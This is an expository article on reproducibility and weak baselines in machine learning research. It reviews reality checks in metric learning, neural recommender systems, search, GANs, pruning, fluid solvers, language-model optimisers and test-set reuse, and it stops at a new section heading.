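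The contrastive loss scored highest on CUB200, though its confidence interval overlapped with that of multi-similarity with pair selection, which scored 67.7%. CosFace was slightly ahead by MAP@R. On the other two datasets, the best newer losses beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 and 3.1 points, with confidence intervals of less than half a point either side. These gains are real, but they are relative improvements of less than 5%.

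Musgrave and colleagues called the trend from 2006 to 2019 relatively flat. That is fair compared with claims of 100% improvement, but it understates the improvement on Cars196, where CosFace made about a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss. CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition, and metric learning researchers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons. But multi-similarity, a metric learning loss, was within half a point of CosFace on Cars196.

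### The baseline from 2016

The low scores for the old losses seem to have come largely from one source. *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (Song, Xiang and colleagues, 2015) proposed a loss that uses every pair of images in a batch. Its version of the contrastive loss split each batch of 128 images into 64 separate pairs, although such a batch contains 8,128 possible pairs. For the triplet loss, it split 120 images into 40 triplets.

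They also set the margin to 1, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found that the best triplet margin was usually around 0.1. The two numbers are not quite on the same scale, because Song and colleagues used squared distances and, according to a table in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019), did not rescale their embeddings, while Musgrave and colleagues rescaled every embedding to length 1. The neglected pairs are therefore firmer evidence of a weak baseline than the margin is.

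Song and colleagues trained GoogleNet with a contrastive loss and reported scores of 26.4% on CUB200, 21.7% on Cars196 and 42% on Online Products. Musgrave and colleagues tested GoogleNet without any metric learning and got 41.1%, 33.9% and 45.2%. The set-ups differed, but readers should have been suspicious of a training method that seemed to leave the network worse than it started. Four later papers, the last from 2019, nevertheless repeated the 26.4%, and three others shared a different set of low figures. Ten papers in the supplement gave a contrastive score for CUB200, and only one reported a higher figure, 55%, than the untuned GoogleNet's.

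If a new loss scored 60% on CUB200, its relative gain would be 127% over a baseline of 26.4%, but only about 0.5% over Musgrave and colleagues' tuned contrastive loss, which scored 59.7% with 128-dimensional embeddings.

Using all the pairs in a batch, as Song and colleagues proposed, does help, but it can also be done with the contrastive loss from 2006, so the benefit doesn't depend on their new formula. Researchers who copied the contrastive loss's old score credited their own formulas with an improvement that anyone could have gotten by using more pairs with that loss.

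### Explaining a gain that isn't there

Metric learning papers usually included a theoretical explanation of why their new loss was better. Musgrave and colleagues pointed out that if the gain doesn't exist, the explanation must be wrong too. For example, the triplet loss should in theory improve on the contrastive loss, which applies the same thresholds to every pair even though some classes vary more than others. But when Musgrave and colleagues tested both, the triplet loss scored lower on all three datasets.

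An account of how a loss changes a network could be correct even if the change doesn't improve the score. In *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?*, Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2022) made saliency maps of the pixels that most affected each embedding in the fourteen sets of trained models. Some of the losses compare images with each other, and others compare each image with a learned reference point for its class. On Online Products, the maps differed more between these two groups than within either. On CUB200, the trained models' maps had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other, but their correlation with the maps of a network that had no metric learning was 0.87. Maps that change so little with metric learning are weak evidence about what a network has learned from a particular loss.

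### How far can the check be trusted?

Musgrave and colleagues used one network, one optimiser and one learning rate for the network's weights. They argued that no theory predicts that changing these would favour a particular loss, and that searching over them too would have taken too much computation. Their small batches are a more serious limitation, because they give losses that compare images fewer pairs to learn from. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, compared with 32,640 in a batch of 256. When they repeated the CUB200 experiments with batches of 256, most results barely changed, but FastAP improved greatly and caught up with the rest. Its poor results in the main experiments were therefore partly due to the small batches.

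The same problem may affect the newer losses' lead. *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025) found that losses with learned reference points, such as CosFace and ArcFace, work well with small batches, but losses that compare images directly overtake them at batches of about 256 to 512. ArcFace's 3-point lead on Online Products came from batches of 32, so it might shrink or disappear with larger ones. The CUB200 experiment can't show whether it would, because Berton and colleagues found that the choice of loss made little difference on that dataset.

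Two other groups had made similar comparisons. One of them, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), trained a different network, ResNet50, with fourteen losses and five runs of each in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*. They also found much smaller differences between losses than the literature indicated, but the contrastive loss did less well than in Musgrave and colleagues' experiments. It trailed one setting of the margin loss, a 2017 method, by 1.6 points on CUB200, 4.1 on Cars196 and 5.2 on Online Products, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found that the margin loss scored below the contrastive loss on all three. Both groups found that the published gains were inflated, but they disagreed on which loss was best.

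One likely reason is how they chose the pairs and triplets. Roth and colleagues trained models with the same triplet loss but different selection methods, and the score on Online Products rose from 67.9% with random triplets to 77.4% with triplets chosen by distance. That 9.5-point gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst losses on the same dataset in Musgrave and colleagues' study.

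A year earlier, Fehérvári and colleagues had compared twelve methods and found that several older ones performed much better than their reputation suggested. On Cars196, the score for Song and colleagues' loss rose from a reported 49.2% to 65.3%, partly because of a better network, while the margin loss fell from 79.6% to 70.4% without the ResNet50 it had originally used. The methods still differed widely, with top scores near 77% and one version of the triplet loss at 61%. Musgrave and colleagues objected that neither this study nor the one by Roth and colleagues had dealt with test-set feedback, though Roth and colleagues describe using small cross-validated searches to set each loss's hyperparameters. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned the methods thoroughly, they found much smaller differences.

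### Did later researchers adopt the stricter protocol?

Some later papers did use Musgrave and colleagues' full procedure of 50 tuning rounds, four folds and ten final runs. *Mean Field Theory in Deep Metric Learning* (Furusawa, 2023) used it to test new losses that borrow an approximation from the physics of magnets. Its MAP@R scores for ArcFace were 26.4, 27.6 and 47.4 on the three datasets, against 26.5, 27.2 and 47.4 in the original study. Furusawa ran the baselines with Musgrave and colleagues' software library, so this is close to a reproduction. The best new losses beat the contrastive loss by 0.8, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Furusawa also reported results under the traditional protocol, which uses the best test score from each run.

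Such papers seem to be in the minority. In *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, DeMoor and Prevost (2024) wrote that most researchers were still tuning on the test set four years after the reality check. They sorted recent methods by whether the developers had used a validation set, and reported results for their own method both ways. On CUB200 it scored 71.8% when tuned on validation data and 72.6% when tuned on the test set. The strongest rival at the same image size, tuned without a validation set, scored 71.9%, so the new method ranked first at that size only when it was tuned on the test set.

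Berton and colleagues kept a fifth of the training data for validation, averaged results over three seeds and reported MAP@R. They tried 34 losses and examined the best 12 in detail. They started from DINOv2, a newer network than any in the 2020 studies. DINOv2 without any further training did about as well on CUB200 as the versions they had trained with metric learning losses.

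## Did neural recommender systems outperform simple methods?

The neglected baselines in metric learning were older ways of training the same kind of network. In recommender systems, the neglected baseline was often a simple calculation based on what similar people had chosen, with no neural network involved.

Shops and streaming services use recommender systems to pick a few items for each person from a large catalogue. In the classic version of the problem, top-$n$ recommendation, the data are a table of who watched, bought or clicked on what. The system ranks the items a person hasn't chosen yet and shows the top $n$. To test it, researchers hide some of each person's choices, train on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear in the top $n$.

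### Borrowing from similar people

Suppose Ana has watched films A and B, Ben has watched A, B and C, Carla has watched A and D, and Dev has watched D and E. A nearest-neighbour method looks for the viewers most similar to Ana. If $\mathbf{r}_u$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which films person $u$ has watched, the similarity between two people is

$$s_{uv} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_u \cdot \mathbf{r}_v}{\|\mathbf{r}_u\|\,\|\mathbf{r}_v\| + h}.$$

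The numerator is the number of films they share, and the denominator adjusts for how many each has watched. With $h = 0$, Ana's similarity is $2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.82$ to Ben, 0.5 to Carla and 0 to Dev. The method scores each film Ana hasn't seen by adding up her similarities to the neighbours who watched it. C scores 0.82 and D scores 0.5, so it recommends C. A system that recommends the most popular film to everyone would give her D, which two people have watched.

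Even this method needs tuning. With $h = 0$, two people who have watched exactly the same films have a similarity of 1, whether they have watched one film or a hundred. With $h = 10$, their similarity is 0.09 for one film and 0.91 for a hundred. A researcher who leaves out $h$, or never varies the number of neighbours, may be testing a much weaker baseline.

An item version also exists, which recommends films whose audiences overlap with those of the films Ana has watched. A closely related method, RP³β, takes random walks from a person to their items, then to other people who chose those items, and then to the other items those people chose, with a correction for popularity.

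### Eighteen neural methods

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for top-n recommendation. When code was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. Only seven papers had working code and at least one usable dataset. For these, they kept the original data and measures, ran each neural method with its reported best settings, and compared it with simple methods, trying 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones.

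One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), a 2018 method that combines the nearest-neighbour idea with a neural network. Its developers had compared it with an item-based nearest-neighbour method that lacked the $h$ term, did not say how they tuned their baselines, and reported that CMN did better on every measure. On CiteULike-a, a collection of academic papers that researchers had saved, CMN put the hidden item in its top five for 80.7% of users, compared with 82.1% for the tuned user-based neighbour method. With lists of ten, the figures were 89.1% and 89.4%. These results have no confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence that nearest neighbours are better than CMN, but they are good evidence against the claim that CMN was clearly better.

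On Epinions, CMN beat the personalised simple methods, with a hit rate of 42.0% against 38.2% for the best of them, but recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 54.3%. A few items account for a large share of the choices in this dataset, and CMN's recommendations were 8 to 25% more popular than those of the simple methods, so it probably beat them by favouring popular items. The CMN paper's own comparison could not have shown this because it did not include the popularity baseline.

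SpectralCF, another 2018 method, found 50% more of the hidden films than the best simple method on the copy of the MovieLens film ratings that its developers shared. On the other two datasets, it lost even to the popularity baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that popular films were far more common in the shared test set than a random split would make them. When they split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, the method's top 20 contained 18.4% of the hidden films, against 18.5% for the popularity baseline and 29.1% for RP³β. They asked the developers about the split but received no explanation.

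The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%. Its lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was smaller. On Netflix film ratings, Mult-VAE's top 20 contained 26.3% of the hidden films and SLIM's contained 25.5%. The two were about equal on a measure that gives more credit for placing hidden films near the top.

### Eleven out of twelve

Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the study to six conferences and 26 papers. They could run the experiments from 12 of the papers, though for three they did not get the published figures. They also added baselines that learn from data without neural networks, such as SLIM. Nearest-neighbour methods and their relatives outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods, and the additional baselines raised the number to 11. The exception,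 Mult-VAE, was clearly ahead on only one dataset.

Test-set feedback was as common here as in metric learning. The code for seven of the 12 papers showed that the developers had chosen the number of training rounds by test score or reported the best test scores from different rounds.

DELF far outperformed every baseline on a dataset of music purchases. Its developers had split the data by date, and more than half of the test items never appeared in the training data. DELF could not have learned anything about these items, but it tended to rank them at the top of its recommendations. Without these items in the test set, DELF did worse than the linear and matrix factorisation baselines.

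### What each kind of check can show

Both studies tested each method under the conditions its own developers had chosen. This is the right design for checking whether a paper's experiment supports its claim, because the developers can't object that the critics picked unfavourable data or programmed the method badly. But the 12 papers used 18 datasets between them, with different splits and measures, so nobody can use the results to rank the neural methods against each other. The critics also mostly relied on the published settings, so the design can't show that a neural method would still lose after more tuning.

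Musgrave and colleagues had used the other design, tuning every method in a common set-up. This lets researchers rank the methods and test them on data their inventors did not select, but the reimplementations may be faulty. One example is GRU4Rec, an early neural network for recommending items during a single visit to a website. Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, recount that Balázs Hidasi, one of its inventors, and a colleague examined six versions written by other people. Many lacked features of the original, and their accuracy could be dramatically lower. So an author whose method does badly in a common set-up can reasonably ask to see the code.

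Results from the two designs broadly agree. Anelli and colleagues compared a dozen algorithms in a common set-up in 2022, and Benigni and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour and linear models ranked highest. However, the largest of the three datasets had just over half a million interactions, and small datasets may favour simple models.

A count such as "11 out of 12" depends on how many baselines the critics try. If they compare one neural method with a dozen baselines and the true differences are small, at least one baseline will probably win by luck. A large gap, or a loss to nearly all the baselines, is much better evidence that the neural method is worse.

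### Tuning matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation became the standard approach during the Netflix Prize, a public contest in film recommendation that ran from 2006 to 2009. It learns a short list of numbers $\mathbf{p}_u$ for each person and $\mathbf{q}_i$ for each item, and predicts how much they match by the dot product

$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \mathbf{p}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}_i = \sum_{f} p_{uf}\, q_{if}.$$

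If one of the numbers happens to measure how violent a film is, the corresponding term in the dot product is large when the film is violent and the viewer likes violence. Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF), from 2017, replaced the dot product with a neural network that could learn other ways of combining the two lists. It became a baseline for most of the later neural methods that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined.

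Steffen Rendle and co-authors compared a network of this kind with the plain dot product in 2020, in the first year of a reproducibility track at the RecSys conference that Said and Bellogín (2026) survey in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*. They found that the dot product did better when properly tuned, and that although a network could learn to imitate it, it does not easily do so. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also found no advantage for NCF. On one set of film ratings, NCF beat the neighbour methods but not the linear ones, and it took four hours to train, while a more accurate linear model, EASE, took 12 seconds.

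In 2022, Rendle and another group of co-authors returned to iALS, a 2008 version of matrix factorisation. According to Benigni and colleagues, they found that it could still compete with much newer models if the lists $\mathbf{p}_u$ and $\mathbf{q}_i$ had thousands of numbers. Researchers who used iALS as a baseline commonly allowed only 64 or 128, often giving every method the same size to make the comparison fair. One of the co-authors, Yehuda Koren, had helped to invent iALS, so this time someone tuning the old method had a reason to make it perform well.

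Few developers of the criticised methods answered their critics' questions. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues got no reply about 10 of the 14 papers whose experiments they could not run. The developers of one neural method, NeuRec, tried to help, but nobody could find out why the new figures differed from the published ones.

### The same test in 2025

Intent-aware recommenders try to infer why somebody is using a service, for example whether a shopper is comparing products or just browsing. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, found 13 recent papers on these models in highly ranked conferences and journals. Five (38%) had code that ran with reasonable effort, almost the same share as the seven out of 18 in 2019. With only 13 papers, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 70%.

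All five models scored below at least one traditional method. For DCCF and BIGCF, the gap is too large to be explained by the choice among many baselines, since both scored below every personalised baseline on all three of their datasets. Their code reproduced the published scores almost exactly, but those scores don't show progress. On Gowalla, a record of places people visited, DCCF's top 20 recommendations contained 18.9% of the hidden items, while the simple methods' lists contained between 21.3% and 24.5%.

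When Shehzad and colleagues ran KGIN's code on a music listening dataset, the score was more than twice the published one. They found that test data had leaked into the training data for 17,290 of the 23,566 users. After they removed the duplicates and split the data again, KGIN scored lower than several simple methods. On a fashion dataset, KGIN took more than 32 hours to train, while the more accurate item-based neighbour method took less than three minutes.

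The other two results are less clear-cut. On Gowalla, DGCF found 13.3% of the hidden items with its published settings, but 17.3% with settings from another research group, close to the 17.9% in the original paper. RP³β still found more, at 18.3%, but using only the published settings would have greatly exaggerated the gap. IDS4NR was less accurate than the simple methods, but its developers had also designed it to recommend less obvious items. On MovieLens, its lists covered about twice as much of the catalogue as those of any baseline. Shehzad and colleagues write that the baselines also won on a combined score for accuracy, coverage and novelty, but in their table IDS4NR has the higher combined score on MovieLens.

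### Graph and diffusion models

Many recent recommenders treat people and items as points in a network and pass information along the links between them. Ferrari Dacrema, Benigni and Ferro (2025), in *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers*, examined ten papers on such graph models, mostly from one conference. Nine of the ten had public code and data, a much higher share than among the intent-aware papers. But slightly less than half of the results came within 2% of the published figures, and some of the code still used test data to decide when to stop training. Most of the models failed to beat simple baselines. A few remained highly competitive and lost narrowly to a single baseline, which could be due to luck.

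Neural methods did better in a 2023 study by Anelli and colleagues, who tuned both graph models and traditional ones. Benigni and colleagues report that the ranking varied by dataset, with at least some graph networks outperforming the traditional methods on some datasets. The best graph network was often UltraGCN, which is much simpler than the others.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data step by step. In recommendation, the data are a person's past choices, and the model's cleaned-up version scores items the person hasn't chosen. Benigni and colleagues re-ran four such models, using ten runs where the original papers had reported single results. The accuracy of one model, GiffCF, varied by as much as 18% between runs. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had assumed that repeated runs of a recommender would probably differ very little, which was sometimes wrong for these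 models.

They also tuned 18 baselines. On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, the top ten of the first model, DiffRec, contained 6.9% of the hidden items, and its best variant reached 8.4%. The item-based neighbour method found 11.3%. DiffRec's developers had included only one non-neural baseline, a form of matrix factorisation called BPR. BPR scored 4.4% even after tuning, and iALS reached only 6.4%, so DiffRec did outperform matrix factorisation here. Its developers' mistake was leaving out the kind of simple method that works well on this dataset.

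On a dataset of Yelp reviews, the neural network Mult-VAE matched the best simple method and did much better than CF-Diff, the diffusion model under test. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) later extended the study to nine diffusion algorithms. They could fully reproduce only 25% of the published results, and simpler methods, once tuned, consistently beat the accuracy reported in the original papers.

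Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Eval4DiRec*. They tested 14 diffusion models in a common set-up, which also fixed details specific to diffusion such as the number of noise-removal steps, and concluded that the approach has strong potential for recommendation. The common set-up helps in choosing among diffusion models, but ranking them against each other can't show that the best one beats a tuned neighbour method. The set-up also changes the task by keeping only five-star ratings and dropping people and films with few such ratings, which reduced a MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings to 223,456. Another team's scores on "MovieLens-1M" may therefore come from quite different data.

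### Accuracy on past choices

All these comparisons measure how well a system predicts choices that people have already made. If Ana would love film E but has never heard of it, a system that recommends E gets no credit, while one that recommends a film she was going to watch anyway gets full credit. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite several studies in which higher accuracy on past data did not lead to recommendations that people liked better. Benigni and colleagues add that such tests are particularly ill-suited to diffusion models, which can generate many plausible sets of choices for the same person, because the tests reward a single, nearly fixed list.

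The simple methods' victories have the same limit. They show that the neural papers had not established their claimed advantage on a measure the neural researchers had chosen themselves, but not that customers would be happier with nearest neighbours. A company has to try both systems on real users to find that out, and Shehzad and colleagues point to reports from YouTube and Netflix of complex models that have worked well in practice.

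## Where else in machine learning did claimed gains vanish, and where did they hold?

Search is similar to recommendation, since both rank a large collection and show the top of the list. In 2009, before neural networks were common in the field, search researchers found that a decade of published gains had produced almost no overall improvement.

### Search engines

Most of this research uses test collections from TREC, a series of shared evaluations. Each collection has documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. The usual score is average precision, which works like metric learning's MAP@R but counts relevant documents anywhere in the ranked list. If a query's two relevant documents rank first and fourth, the share of documents that are relevant is 1 at the first position and 0.5 over the first four, so the score is $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$.

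Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, compared results on TREC collections from papers at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, but there was little evidence that ranking had improved overall. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009), reports that the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, mostly variants of the same few. On one of the original collections, the free search program Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. One web task, topic distillation, did show steady improvement.

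The title refers to gains that overlap. A new method that finds documents containing synonyms of the query's words will improve a basic system, but may add nothing to one that already expands queries with related words. If every team tests its idea on a basic system, they can all report real gains while the best available system stays the same.

To check whether anything had changed, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected scores on a 2004 TREC collection from 109 papers. A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below the median entry in the original evaluation, and only six papers beat its best entry, which had scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.369, dated from 2009.

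Yang and colleagues then added five neural models, one at a time, to a well-tuned classical system that scored 0.303. Four of the combinations scored between 0.300 and 0.305, and the fifth, with DRMM, scored 0.315, a significant gain even after correction for the number of models. The test was hard for the neural models because they had judgments for only 249 queries to learn from. Yang and colleagues also mention a new paper by MacAvaney and colleagues that used contextualised word embeddings. It reported only a different measure, scoring 0.538, compared with 0.472 for DRMM and 0.451 for the classical system. The set-ups may have differed, but the new model's lead over DRMM is about three times DRMM's lead over the classical system.

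### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers proposed many variants with different losses. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, gave seven of them the same architecture and the same tuning budget of 100 random settings per dataset. They retrained the best version of each 50 times with different seeds. The score, FID, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. These are the averages for the original GAN with its "non-saturating" loss and for two later variants:

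| Method | Digits | Clothing | Small photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no GAN variant consistently outperformed the original, and that a worse algorithm with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. In their own table, however, WGAN ties with the original on digits and beats it on the other three datasets. Each average comes from about 50 runs, so those three margins are far too large to be explained by random seeds. But good settings for WGAN carried over poorly from one dataset to another, so a researcher who couldn't run a full search might still do better with the original.

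### Smaller networks

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing weights, usually with further training afterward to recover lost accuracy. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) surveyed 81 papers to find out which methods worked best, but could not determine this from the literature. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common combination of dataset and network design appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any other pruning method.

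Blalock and colleagues pruned over 800 networks. At one setting, the same method gave 88% or 61% accuracy depending on the random seed. One method could also look better than another because it pruned a different trained network, even though it never did better when both pruned the same one.

The basic claim that pruning works still held up, though. Many papers had independently found that removing the smallest weights compresses a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. They had also found that many methods beat removing weights at random, at least when removing a lot of them. But researchers didn't know whether pruning methods had improved.

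### Solvers for fluid equations

Engineers simulate flowing air or water by solving partial differential equations on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers claim that neural networks can solve these equations faster.

Suppose a standard solver takes 1,000 seconds on a fine grid, and a network trained on its output takes one second with 1% error. If the standard solver can also reach 1% error in one second on a coarse grid, the network is no faster at that accuracy. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) therefore counts a comparison as fair only if it uses an efficient standard method for the equation and is made at equal accuracy or equal running time.

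McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard methods, and 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) failed at least one condition for a fair comparison. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim then re-ran ten comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One claimed speed-up of up to 1,000 times became a tenfold slowdown. Another shrank from 1,000-fold to sevenfold, which is still a large gain. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole literature.

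McGreivy and Hakim also estimated how often researchers leave out bad news. They looked at physics-informed neural networks, another approach to the same equations, which specialists know are much slower than standard solvers at ordinary simulation. In a random sample of 60 articles on these networks, 8% mentioned relative speed or computational requirements in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver.

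Other sciences have made a different mistake with machine learning, called leakage, in which a model gets information in training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, a model that predicts infections from hospital records will look excellent if the records include antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, examined papers that use a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim. According to McGreivy and Hakim, this work covered 294 articles with reproducibility problems in 17 fields, and leakage was a common fault.

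### Optimisers for language models

An optimiser is the rule that uses a network's errors to adjust its weights. AdamW, which scales the adjustment of each weight separately, has long been the standard for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. Alternatives such as Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix and even out the update across its directions. Their inventors typically claimed that these optimisers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW did.

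Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned the settings of each optimiser separately. They defined the speed-up as

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{rival}}},$$

where $D$ is the amount of text needed to reach the same prediction error. Tuning only AdamW's learning rate, in a recipe that several earlier papers had used as their baseline, made a small model train up to twice as fast. Against a tuned AdamW, no rival exceeded 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best managed about 1.1. A curve fitted to these results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

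Later results at larger scale were better for Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, found that Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently outperformed AdamW on models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. This doesn't directly refute the prediction, which assumed much less text per parameter. The NVIDIA team also used very large batches, where AdamW does badly. Still, the result shows that extrapolating from a careful re-test can also mislead readers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the gain of about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters and raised it to 20–30% by holding the overall size of the weights and updates fixed.

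Whether Muon beats AdamW also depends on what is measured. In the small models tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon's extra calculations took over half of the training time, and AdamW did better on language when the two had equal time. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, AdamW gives better results after fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

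### Test sets that survived heavy use

By 2019, researchers had been choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the reported progress was due to this reuse. They collected 10,000 new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images.

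Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. If $L_S$ is a model's error on the old test set, $L_{S'}$ its error on the new one, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its expected errors on endless supplies of each kind of photograph, then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The first term is the effect of reuse, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of photograph, and the third is luck in drawing the new sample, which was at most about one point. To separate the first two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer designs had benefited from more years of test-set feedback, so if reuse were to blame, they should have lost more. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

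$$1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2,$$

so a 10-point lead on the old photographs became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. The order of the models hardly changed.

The new photographs were probably harder to classify. Recht and colleagues had judged how clear each image was by the share of paid workers who agreed that it matched its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that selecting images by this noisy estimate biases the new test set. After they measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

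Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, offers a cleaner test. During a contest, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depends on another part, on which they get no feedback. Most contests split the data at random, so neither part should be harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top entries, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had small test sets or splits that weren't random. In a contest on brain recordings, for instance, the organisers had divided the data by person.

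Simple statistics explain part of this. If someone fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them all on $n$ examples, there is a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 10,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, that is 1.1 points. With 200 test examples it is 18 points, which is why small contests are risky. Real researchers use earlier scores to design later models, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them, and someone determined to exploit the feedback could do far more damage. In practice they mostly use it to choose among sensible designs.

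Testing many models on the same test set gives researchers fewer chances of a lucky score than the number of models suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make very similar predictions, and showed that this lets a test set be reused more times before its scores become unreliable. If two models make almost the same mistakes, testing the second adds little chance of a better score through luck.

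An error of under one point is small compared with the 26 points between AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, and the best classifier of 2018. But it can decide which of two similar methods wins, as it did for the metric learning method that ranked first only when its developers tuned it on the test set. Sharing a test set also has the advantage that papers can share a results table, which pruning researchers did not have. Lin (2018) observed that in natural language processing, each paper copied the previous table and added a row, which made it hard to leave out strong competitors.

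### Why the failure rate is not a base rate

The problems found in 60 out of 76 articles on fluid solvers and 11 out of 12 neural recommenders don't imply a similar rate across machine learning, because researchers spend months on a reality check when they already suspect a problem. Suppose 20 of 100 subfields have serious problems, and critics examine 12 of these and 3 of the healthy ones. They will find serious problems in 80% of the subfields they examine, though only 20% of all subfields have them.

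A systematic review such as McGreivy and Hakim's avoids choosing individual papers because they look suspect, but the reviewers still had a reason to choose that subfield. Selection can also make problems look rarer, because critics usually need working code, and teams that share it may be more careful than average. The Kaggle study is the least affected by selection because Roelofs and colleagues chose contests by popularity and type of scoring. However, it measured only the harm from reusing test data. Contest entrants also have no reason to handicap a rival's method, whereas the developer of a new method has a reason to handicap the baseline.

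These cases show that weak comparisons can persist for years in quite different parts of machine learning, but not how common such comparisons are across the field.

### Progress despite unsound papers

Any prediction based on this record also has to account for how much machine learning improved over the same years. On Recht and colleagues' new photographs, which nobody could have used for tuning, AlexNet got 44% right and the best models of 2018 got 72%, half the error rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes language models designed to handle a million tokens at once, roughly several long novels.

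A large gain is better evidence of real progress than a small one, but only when the baseline is strong. A gain of 28 points on new photographs is hard to produce by tuning or luck. But comparing against a badly chosen solver can easily produce a claimed 1,000-fold speed-up, and the most impressive claims about fluid solvers were the most suspect.

A claimed gain is more credible when other researchers get the same effect in their own work, as happened with pruning, than when the paper is widely cited. The original paper on physics-informed neural networks had over 9,000 citations, but the method is far slower than standard solvers at ordinary simulation. It has done better on other problems, such as inferring unknown quantities from data. Neural Collaborative Filtering likewise became a popular baseline without being shown to outperform a tuned dot product.

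Adoption is stronger evidence for a method when a bad choice would hurt the adopter. DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with Muon, citing faster and more stable training, and kept AdamW for a few components. A company like this can try ten published ideas and keep the one that lowers its own error, and it will make progress even if the other nine papers were wrong. But it has to pay for the nine failed trials, and it needs a way to measure which idea worked.

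## What in machine learning's research culture produced these errors?

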